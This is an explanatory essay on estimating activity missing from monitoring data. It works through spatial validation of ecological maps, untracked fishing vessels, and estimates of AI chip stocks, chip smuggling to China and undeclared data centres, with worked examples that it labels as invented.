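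Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much this matters for maps of forest biomass, the mass of trees above ground. They averaged inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite and 27 environmental variables. They tested it first by random ten-fold cross-validation, and then by dividing the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 kilometres across and predicting the biomass in each cluster from the others.

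| Test | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Guessing the training average every time | none | 82 |

In another test, they predicted 1,000 squares one at a time, each after deleting all training squares within a set distance of it. With no deletion, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away and to practically zero beyond 100 kilometres.

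The model seems to have learned where the squares are more than what the forest in them is like. A model that used only map coordinates did about as well, and the satellite and environmental variables were enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The usual diagnostic, a check for spatial patterns in the model's errors, showed no problem under random cross-validation.

Marsaglia and colleagues tested the Mediterranean trawling model with ten-part cross-validation. If they assigned cells to the parts at random, the model has had only the easier kind of test, because many held-out cells would have been close to cells used for training. The cells are 22 kilometres wide, and one of the model's predictors describes the surrounding cells, so a held-out cell would also share information with its neighbours in the training data.

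### The objection to distant test sites

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reply that tests like Ploton's can greatly overstate a map's error. A map's accuracy is its average error over every square, and many squares may lie close to a training site. Testing only at sites far from the training sites measures the error where prediction is hardest.

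They demonstrated this on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then trained random forests on samples of 500 squares and compared the real error with the estimates from different tests. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

Random cross-validation gave nearly unbiased estimates of the error when the training squares were spread evenly or chosen at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error under all three patterns, severely so for the one that deletes nearby training data (here, within 350 kilometres). Only a separate random sample of test squares gave unbiased estimates in every case, even though some of those squares were close to training squares.

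Wadoux and colleagues conclude that a random sample is the only sound way to validate a map. For a fishing fleet, that would mean putting position loggers on randomly chosen untracked vessels. Their results still don't justify random cross-validation for the forests in Ploton's study, because the inventory plots there form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and both teams found random cross-validation too optimistic for plots arranged that way.

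Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose making the test about as hard as the actual task. They measure how far the places to be mapped are from their nearest training site, then choose test groups so that the hidden sites are about as far from their nearest remaining training site. When they repeated the Amazon experiment with this method, its error estimates were reliable for random, uneven and clustered training data. But when the training squares all came from one region and the predictions were for another, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including theirs and spatial cross-validation.

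The choice of test should therefore depend on where the untracked vessels are. Hiding randomly chosen vessels may be a fair test if untracked vessels work among tracked ones and differ from them only by chance. But a model trained off Italy and Spain and applied off Egypt has to extrapolate to another region, and even a test that hides large areas of the northern Mediterranean would probably overstate its accuracy there.

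### Holding out whole fleets

Hiding one fleet at a time still provides something that random tests can't, which is evidence of how much fleets differ. Suppose an analyst has six well-tracked fleets and predicts each from the other five. The ratios of actual to predicted hours are 0.70, 0.80, 0.95, 1.05, 1.20 and 1.30. They average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.23, so a 95% range for a seventh fleet is

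$$1\pm2.57\times0.23\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac16}\approx 0.36\text{ to }1.64 .$$

The factor 2.57 is large because there are only six fleets. A prediction of 100,000 hours for the seventh fleet would have a range of 36,000 to 164,000. Adding thousands of map cells from the same six fleets would hardly narrow that range. The published interval of ±16% for Egypt looks very narrow by comparison, although these six ratios are invented and real fleets might differ less.

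The calculation treats the seventh fleet as another draw from the same population as the first six. If all six fish under European Union rules and the seventh doesn't, even the wide range may be too narrow.

### Measuring overlap with the area of applicability

Before applying a model to new cases, an analyst can check whether they resemble any training case. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a measure of this resemblance for maps. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error applies on average.

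The method first divides each predictor by its standard deviation and multiplies it by its importance in the model, so that differences in irrelevant predictors count for little. It then finds the distance $d_k$ from new case $k$ to the nearest training case and divides it by $\bar d$, the average distance between pairs of training cases:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d}.$$

This dissimilarity index is 0 if the new case is identical to a training case. Suppose a model predicts fishing hours from vessel length (importance 1) and distance from port (importance 0.4). An untracked 9-metre boat works 10 kilometres further from port than the most similar tracked vessel, which is 14 metres long. If the standard deviations are 5 metres and 40 kilometres, the standardized, weighted differences are 1 and 0.1, so $d_k=\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx1.0$. If $\bar d$ is 1.5, the boat's index is 0.67.

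Whether 0.67 is too high depends on the index values of the training cases. The analyst calculates each value using the case's distance to the nearest case in a different part of the cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma tried several cut-offs in 972 simulated mapping tasks. With a cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training values, the error inside the area was about equal to the cross-validation error, while the error outside was considerably larger. The 2021 version of their work uses a different rule, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for assessing spatial models. That rule sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values ran from 0.10 to 0.20, the cut-off would be 0.35 and the boat would be well outside the area.

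This is a useful check on overlap because the model's output may not show when overlap is poor. Random forest intervals are often based on how much the trees' predictions differ, and they can stay the same width however far the model extrapolates.

However, the index covers only the recorded predictors. Many cells off Egypt probably resemble some northern cell in depth, distance from shore and number of detections, so they could fall inside the area of applicability even if Egyptian vessels fished half as long per detection. The importance weights also come from the training data. If every training vessel lands its catch at a similar time of day, landing time will have little weight in the index, even for a fleet that lands at a very different time.

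The choice of cross-validation method also affects the area. Linnenbrink and colleagues found that random cross-validation produced a much smaller area than the other methods because its test cases are so close to the training data. A high accuracy score from random cross-validation may therefore be correct but apply to only a small part of the map.

### Records made for another purpose

Logbooks, landings and fuel sales are useful for testing an estimate because they don't come from the tracker, but only if the analyst didn't use them to build or adjust the estimate.

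Many such comparisons check the monitored part of the total. Natale, Gibin and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Fishing Effort through AIS Data*, used the speed of Swedish vessels to identify when they were fishing, and judged the method sufficiently accurate after checking it against detailed logbooks. This supports the labelling of AIS positions but not any estimate for vessels without AIS. *Fishing effort dynamics around the Galápagos Marine Reserve* likewise reports that reconstructed catches support Global Fishing Watch's effort estimates when vessels use AIS properly, reception is good and records show their fishing gear, which are the conditions under which the least data are missing.

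Comparisons with government tracking data can show how much activity is missing from monitoring data. *Habitat selection differs between social and solitary foraging in a wide-ranging seabird* cites one by Shepperson and colleagues, in which AIS captured a quarter of the fishing time that VMS recorded. That comparison did not separate gear types, and the gap is probably smaller for trawlers, which are often large enough to need AIS.

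An analyst can test an estimate for untracked vessels against landings, but needs a catch rate to convert hours into tonnes. Suppose a model predicts 100,000 hours of trawling off one country, and trawlers there catch 40 kilograms an hour. The ports should record 4,000 tonnes, but they record 2,800. The trawlers could have fished 30% fewer hours than predicted, the catch rate could be 28 kilograms an hour, or crews could have landed 1,200 tonnes without reporting it. If trawlers burn 60 litres of fuel per hour fished, including travel, and the ports sold them about 6 million litres, the predicted hours look plausible and unreported landings become more likely. Fuel use and catch rates are themselves often measured on better-monitored vessels, so this check can have the same transportability problem as the estimate.

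### When a new rule reveals untracked vessels

The strongest test is to predict what untracked vessels do, then compare the prediction with their tracks once a rule requires them to carry a tracking device. Two rule changes show what such a test might reveal and where it could fall short.

In May 2014, the European Union made AIS compulsory for fishing vessels over 15 metres. Natale and colleagues examined data from January to August of that year and found that around 75% of these vessels had adopted it. The remaining quarter were slower to comply, and their activity may well be the hardest to predict.

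In June 2017, Indonesia became the first country to publish its VMS data. The release added nearly 5,000 vessels to a database of about 60,000, an increase of only 8%, but according to Global Fishing Watch it revealed commercial fishing in vast areas where it had been invisible. Multiplying the old AIS map by any factor would still have shown no fishing in those areas.

The new data were also incomplete, covering only vessels of 30 gross tons or more, typically at least 16 metres long. Mongabay's *monitoring hack shines a light on fishing boats* (2019) reports fishing grounds where satellites that detect lights at night found many boats, none of them using VMS. An analyst who tested a model only on the newly published tracks would have learned nothing about those boats.

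Both changes measured a gap in the tracking data, but neither tested an earlier prediction of the missing hours. The Union's extension of tracking to boats under 12 metres from 2028 could provide such a test. Analysts could publish predictions for each country and gear type beforehand, along with a simple baseline such as the average hours of slightly larger boats. Governments would then need to release only the totals for each group, so the tracks could stay private. A model that did no better than the baseline would add little, as with Ploton's biomass model, which barely improved on guessing the average.

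The rule may also change how the boats fish. Suppose the model predicts 400 hours per boat and the new trackers record 300. If landings per boat also fall by a quarter when the rule takes effect, the boats have probably cut back, and 400 may have been right for the earlier period. If landings stay the same, the prediction was probably too high. Small boats that some countries exempt until the end of 2029 could serve as a comparison group, but only for landings, because they have no trackers.

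### What hidden trackers can't show

Every tracker that an analyst hides comes from a vessel that chose to broadcast or had to. The test therefore measures

$$E\bigl[(Y-\hat m(X))^2\mid R=1\bigr],$$

the average squared error for tracked vessels, whereas the estimate needs to be accurate for $R=0$. No way of dividing the tracked vessels into training and test groups changes this.

An analyst can still measure how much error a given pattern of hiding would cause by deleting tracked vessels in that pattern and predicting their hours from the rest. Suppose that of 100 tracked vessels, 50 fish 800 hours a year and 50 fish 400. If the analyst deletes 50 at random, the remaining vessels average about 600 hours, so the predicted total for the deleted vessels is about right. If the analyst instead deletes 40 of the busy vessels and 10 of the others, as if busy captains were more likely to hide, the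 remaining vessels average 480 hours. That average predicts 24,000 hours for the deleted vessels, a third less than the 36,000 they actually fished.

This shows how sensitive the estimate is to hiding, but not how much hiding takes place. Measuring the amount of hiding requires evidence from the hidden vessels themselves, such as radar images taken during gaps or random inspections. Vessels caught by a coastguard are less reliable evidence, because the most skilful hiders are the least likely to be caught.

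### When averages travel

A well-tested average can still mislead when applied to a different population. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* uses the overall share of untracked vessels, 16%, as a single correction "for simplicity", although it reports that 87% of fishing vessels and 9% of other vessels were untracked.

If a share $\delta$ of vessels is untracked, there are $\delta/(1-\delta)$ untracked vessels for every tracked one. The study counted an average of 2.5 vessels in the bay that reported themselves as fishing vessels. If 16% of vessels were untracked, there would be about 0.5 more, and if 87% were untracked, there would be about 17 more.

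The 16% is a reasonable choice for the bay's total traffic, but it depends on the mix of vessels there. The three percentages imply that only about 9% of the vessels were fishing vessels. In a bay where half the vessels were fishing vessels, the same rates for each type would give an untracked share of 48%.

The 16% is also based on little data. The global radar map has only about seven data points in Tokyo Bay, from 2017 to 2021, and the study applies them to traffic in 2024. More than 90% of the vessels the study counted were stationary, many of them at berths close to shore. The radar map leaves out the kilometre nearest the coast, so it has no data on tracking at those berths.

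*Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* assumes that 21% of vessels of every type in the Baltic are untracked, while noting that AIS use is particularly poor among fishing vessels. The radar map stops at 59.1 degrees north, so the figure for Baltic waters beyond that, including the Gulf of Bothnia, comes entirely from further south. The study counted an average of 378 vessels that reported themselves as fishing vessels. An untracked share of 21% implies about 100 more, but if the true share for fishing vessels were 60%, there would be about 570 more.

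Both studies include the correction only in the upper margin of error, so their main vessel counts don't depend on it, but the margins for fishing vessels are unreliable.

Errors can spread further when one map is used to make another. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) describes global soil maps that used modelled climate maps as inputs, and later maps of trees and soil animals that used those soil maps. Each step treated the previous predictions as true values.

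### What a trustworthy estimate reports

In the same article, Meyer and Pebesma argue that global maps should be published only with properly derived measures of accuracy, overall and for each location. They want mapmakers to grey out areas where conditions differ too much from the training data. Anyone publishing an estimate of unmonitored activity should also state which population it covers, what assumption links the unmonitored cases to the monitored ones, and which tests the method has passed. The estimate's range should allow for the possibility that the linking assumption is wrong.

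For the invented fleet, the report could be quite short:

The fleet's 1,000 registered vessels fished about 780,000 hours last year. Trackers recorded 300,000 of these hours. We estimated the rest by assuming that untracked vessels fish as much as tracked ones of the same size. None of the 250 vessels under 12 metres carries a tracker, so we extrapolated their hours. When we hid the records from one port at a time, the predicted totals were within 25% of the recorded ones. We could not test the method on vessels that avoid tracking. If untracked vessels fish between half and one and a half times as much as tracked ones of the same size, the total is between 540,000 and 1,020,000 hours.

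The port test is invented too, and another analyst might prefer a wider range. But readers can see which assumption produces the range and replace the multipliers with their own. The range also includes the 864,000 hours from the earlier example in which 60 small vessels hide their fishing. None of the tests on tracked vessels could have revealed that case.

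## Estimating AI chips missing from public records

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, usually in clusters of thousands in one data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI, publishes a list of these clusters and estimates that the list covered 10–20% of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025. Analysts can estimate the rest by scaling up from the list, or by subtracting the chips whose owners they know from the number that manufacturers sold.

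Both routes need a common unit, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, measured by a chip's rated number of 8-bit calculations per second. The unit is crude because it ignores memory speed. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, has about a seventh of the H100's rated speed, but its fast memory lets it run some trained models about as well as an H100.

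### Scaling up a list of clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the list in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. A cluster qualified if it was on one campus and had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading cluster at the time. To measure coverage, they compared the listed chips with outside estimates of how many chips each company owned and how many of each type manufacturers had made.

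| Group | Share on the list | Total implied by 100,000 listed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 43% | 233,000 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 500,000 |
| Eight large companies together | 15% | 667,000 |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | about 2% | 5,000,000 |

An analyst who doesn't know which of these groups the unlisted owners resemble could defend any of the totals.

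The rates are uncertain. Microsoft's 20% represents a range of 14–25%, because Pilz and colleagues had to infer its purchases from its share of Nvidia's revenue. Their detailed breakdown gives AWS 0% rather than 10%. The 10% probably includes 20,000 chips that they left out of the breakdown because Amazon hadn't said whether they were on one campus. For the Chinese market, the breakdown shows 2,000 listed chips out of at least 1.2 million, or less than 0.2%. The published 2% may include another 30,000 chips, probably belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that were excluded for a similar reason. At 2%, each listed chip stands for 50, and at 0.2% it stands for 500. At 0%, which is also Apple's rate, overlap fails and no multiplier can give an estimate.

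The 15% average is the eight companies' 340,000 listed chips divided by the roughly 2.1 to 2.5 million they own. Meta accounts for 44% of the listed chips. The rate for the other seven companies is 9–11%, and at that rate 100,000 listed chips would imply about a million owned.

An analyst can calculate a coverage rate only with a separate estimate of the total. Dividing the 340,000 listed chips by 15% gives about 2.3 million, which is the ownership figure that Pilz and colleagues started from. Scaling up adds information only when the analyst applies the rate to another company or a later year, which requires coverage to be similar there (transportability). The early-2025 rate may already be a poor guide to late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The list would have to grow as fast to keep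 the same coverage.

A dual-system estimate, which doesn't need a known total, works badly here. Pilz and colleagues looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match on their list for about half. If the list held half of all chips, its 1.2 million would imply a total of 2.4 million, but manufacturers had made between 9.6 and 13.1 million. The largest training runs use the largest clusters, which companies have most reason to publicise, so the two lists tend to contain the same clusters. Some clusters are on Pilz and colleagues' list only because someone described the training run.

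### Whether the list is representative

Pilz and colleagues accept that coverage is uneven, but they believe the overall distribution is "broadly representative". They rely on it for comparisons between countries and between public and private owners, and decline to compare companies or chip types. Such comparisons need roughly equal coverage of every group. If group $k$ has listed computing power $L_k$ and coverage $c_k$, its true share is

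$$S_k=\frac{L_k/c_k}{\sum_j L_j/c_j}.$$

The United States has about 75% of the listed computing power and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues compared their list with the market research firm IDC's totals for China and found that it covered 10–20% of the computing power there, similar to their estimate for the whole list. But rates within that range can still differ by a factor of two. If the list covered 10% of Chinese computing power, 20% of American and 15% of the rest, China's true share would be 25%. If the Chinese and American rates were swapped, it would be 8%.

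Later estimates suggest that the list was about right for the United States and too high for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 analysis of customs records and Chinese production that put 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Part of the difference comes from dates and units. China's 15% share on the list is based on 16-bit calculations. In H100-equivalents, the list has 110,000 for China, 850,000 for the United States and 50,000 for the European Union, which makes China's share about 11% of the three combined.

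The list could overstate China's share of computing power even though Chinese companies have reasons to keep quiet. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage. They are right about the amount of computing power, but China's share can still be too high if the list misses a larger fraction of other countries' computing power.

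The list misses much of the computing power in Google's own chips, called TPUs. They make up about 2% of the listed computing power from known manufacturers, but Epoch AI later estimated that they made up almost 20% of the world total at the end of 2025. Some of that gap reflects growth during 2025, but Pilz and colleagues had already estimated that their data covered less than 4% of TPUs. Nvidia and AMD gain customers when buyers announce large clusters. Google had kept its chips in its own data centres, so it had less reason to advertise them.

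Governments publish more than companies do, so the list overstates the public share of clusters. If it included half of public clusters but only an eighth of private ones, a public share of 20% on the list would mean a true share of about 6%. The main finding, that companies overtook governments and universities after 2019, would still hold after this correction.

### Starting from chips sold

Chip sales give analysts a total that doesn't depend on owners announcing their clusters. Manufacturers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers most of them from revenue. For Nvidia, the number of chips of model $k$ sold in a given period is roughly

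$$N_k=\frac{R\,h\,s_k}{P_k},$$

where $R$ is revenue from AI computing products, $h$ is the share that comes from hardware, $s_k$ is model $k$'s share of that revenue and $P_k$ is its average price. Nvidia reported computing revenue of $102.3 billion for the fiscal year to January 2025. If 97% came from hardware, 80% of that from the H100 and the similar H200, and the average price was $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of them. Epoch AI's price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, gives anything from 2.5 to 3.2 million. Only the revenue is an audited figure. The shares come mostly from remarks on earnings calls, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

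Estimates for other manufacturers involve more guesswork. For TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and estimates what each chip costs to make and how much profit Broadcom adds. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

Nvidia's chief executive disclosed figures for chip sales outside China up to October 2025, which provide a check on the model. He reported 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model's total in H100-equivalents was about 7% too low. The Hopper comparison isn't a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit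 this disclosure.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. The researchers put 1.3 million at two large sites and reasoned that these held about half of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million, and the document's figures for the two sites come to about 1 million, or some 70% of that total. The estimate was therefore well above the true figure, because it put too many chips at the two sites and too large a share elsewhere. The difference between the central estimate of 2.5 million and the disclosed 1.4 million is about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

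Epoch AI's estimate of the world total has also risen. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the January 2026 estimate of over 15 million, which had grown to around 20 million by April. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. You and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 sales at 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

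These are cumulative sales up to the end of 2025, so they include chips that had not yet been installed or had already failed. The stock in late 2026 must be far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

### Who owns them

To work out who bought the chips, Epoch AI again starts with Nvidia's remarks to investors. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half is split among companies. Epoch AI averages their figures, then adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips were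 taking up less of Meta's budget during a rapid AI build-out.

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners. It estimates the holdings of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the capacity of its data centres, and China's legal Nvidia purchases mainly from sales of the chips designed for that market. The remaining chips go into a category called "Other", which covers smaller cloud companies and any other buyers that the analysts couldn't identify or chose not to show separately.

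At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, and xAI held about 3%. These shares add up to roughly 16 million, which leaves about 4 million without a known owner.

### The error in the remainder

Suppose both figures have a standard error of 10%, which is 2 million for the total and 1.6 million for the chips with known owners. This is about the precision that the TPU interval implies, if it is a 90% interval. When the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

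$$\sqrt{2.0^2+1.6^2}\approx2.6\text{ million}.$$

The remainder of 4 million therefore has a 95% interval from about −1 million to 9 million. This estimate is very poor, even though the estimates of the total and the known holdings are fairly good, because subtraction removes most of the quantity but none of the error. Estimating the remainder to within 10% would require standard errors of about 1.6% for both the total and the known holdings.

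The errors may partly cancel because Epoch AI calculates most Nvidia holdings by multiplying Nvidia's total sales by each company's share, so an overestimate of sales raises both the total and the known holdings. If known owners held exactly 80% of the total, the remainder would be 20% of it, and a 10% error in the total would add only 0.4 million of error to the remainder. The 80% is also uncertain, and a standard error of five percentage points would contribute 1 million, for a combined error of about 1.1 million. This is an improvement, although the remainder then depends almost entirely on the analysts' opinion of who bought what.

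Even a precise remainder would not measure how many chips are being hidden. Most of the 4 million probably belong to cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses that have never had a reason to publish their purchases. The remainder also excludes any chips that known owners hold at sites nobody outside the company has identified.

### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers through shell companies and brokers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

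The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips are already in the sales total of 20 million, because their manufacturers sold them to someone, so adding them would count them twice. Subtraction could not have detected them, because they make up only about 3% of the total, which has a standard error of 10%, or 2 million chips. Removing all of them would change the remainder of 4 million by only a quarter of its standard error. The correction to Amazon's Trainium2 chips was larger than the whole smuggling estimate. Evidence of smuggling has to come from court cases, shipping records or people who sell the chips.

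The first of Epoch AI's two calculations adds up alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

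Epoch AI discounts the alleged smuggling totals because courts haven't proved most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, using 25% as the central value. The 90% range for that share is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying 530,000 by 25% suggests that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 remained after the discounts. Dividing 130,000 by 10% gives 1.3 million, and dividing it by 80% gives about 160,000.

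The detection rate affects this estimate more than any other input. Epoch AI chose it partly from studies of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Chip shipments, unlike tax returns, have no random audits from which to estimate the rate. A rate borrowed from other fields could be badly wrong if, for example, one large scheme is easier to discover than a thousand small ones.

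The second calculation covers the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and traders advertise for customers. It follows a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips that year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to nearly 150,000. With higher sales in 2025, this method gives a cumulative total of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

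The published estimate averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval is narrower than either original, and its lower end of 290,000 is higher than both of theirs. This would be reasonable if the two calculations had unrelated errors, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some chips seen on sale in 2025 could be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The narrower interval is therefore not a gain in precision from two separate measurements.

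 The real uncertainty is probably wider.

Other estimates are in the same range, but they aren't independent either. CNAS (2025), the think tank whose method Epoch AI adapted, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from that figure, added its own simulation for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the article's 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000.

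Trade records provide newer evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for individual purchases and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The records show that such purchases happen, but finding 56 chips provides little evidence about a total in the hundreds of thousands.

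### Two estimates of China's computing power

ChinaTalk's article on supply estimates all the computing power available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
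| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The largest and least certain component combines reports on data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere with a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's later one would raise the total to about 3 million.

A companion article from ChinaTalk starts from demand and also reaches 2.8 million. (It quotes the supply estimate as 2.7 million, perhaps from an earlier version.) The calculation has four steps:

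1. Chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Installed chips that serve these uses are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. If each training chip works for 2,336 hours a year, that requires another 128,000.
4. These add up to about 558,000. Dividing by 20%, the assumed share of China's whole fleet in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

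The last step assumes that 20% of China's chips are in use, which multiplies the estimate by five. At 30% the estimate is 1.9 million chips, and at 10% it is 5.6 million. The article bases this range on conversations and commonly used figures. But anyone who says that a fifth of China's chips are in use must already have some idea of how many chips China has. The demand estimate may therefore depend on earlier supply estimates, much as a coverage rate depends on the total used to calculate it.

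The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. The average number working at a given moment is 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), or about 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

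The two totals also cover different sets of chips. The 20% applies to chips that China has purchased, whereas more than a third of the supply total is chips in other countries. Without those, the supply estimate is 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk says that the two authors didn't share their numbers until they had finished, so neither could have adjusted an estimate to match the other. That rules out one kind of dependence, but the close match still isn't strong evidence. If both ranges are treated as 90% intervals, two sound, independent estimates would fall within 4% of each other only about one time in 15. Much of the match is therefore luck, and the 2.8 million estimate is no more certain than the supply estimate alone.

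Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI are a more convincing cross-check because they start from different reported facts. One converts OpenAI's disclosed electrical power into a number of chips and gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The other divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The methods were further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

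An official total could serve the same purpose for China. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply article cited a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If that total refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is closer to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China than to the 2.8 million in its headline.

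## Estimating undeclared AI data centres

Chip sales can show that computing power exists without showing where it is, which inspectors need to know. The international agreements that would require owners to report their AI data centres are still only proposals. Most sites missing from public lists today are therefore like small boats that are not required to carry AIS. They would become undeclared sites only if an agreement took effect and their owners still did not report them.

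Counting sites also requires defining a site. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts a group of neighbouring buildings as one site if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. Counting each building separately would increase the number of sites but not their total computing power.

### What would replace trackers and radar

Each part of the fishing method has a rough counterpart:

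| In fishing | For AI data centres | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| AIS broadcasts | Owners' declarations or public listings | Listings only |
| Radar images of whole coasts | Satellite images, electricity records and building permits | All three, but analysts mostly use them to check sites they have already heard of |
| Tracked vessels, as training data | Sites with known capacity | About 100 listed sites, most without disclosed chip numbers |
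| Fleet register | Records of chips made and sold | Estimated totals without locations |

The biggest gap is in the second row. Radar satellites photograph a stretch of coast whether or not anyone expects to find vessels there, but Epoch AI, which keeps the most detailed public list of AI data centres, usually searches for a site only after getting a lead. Its *Methodology* describes finding sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then looking for them in images. For example, after a newspaper reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. This is a good way to build a list, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many sites it misses.

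Three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse in these images: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the electrical power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power, and then the number of chips:

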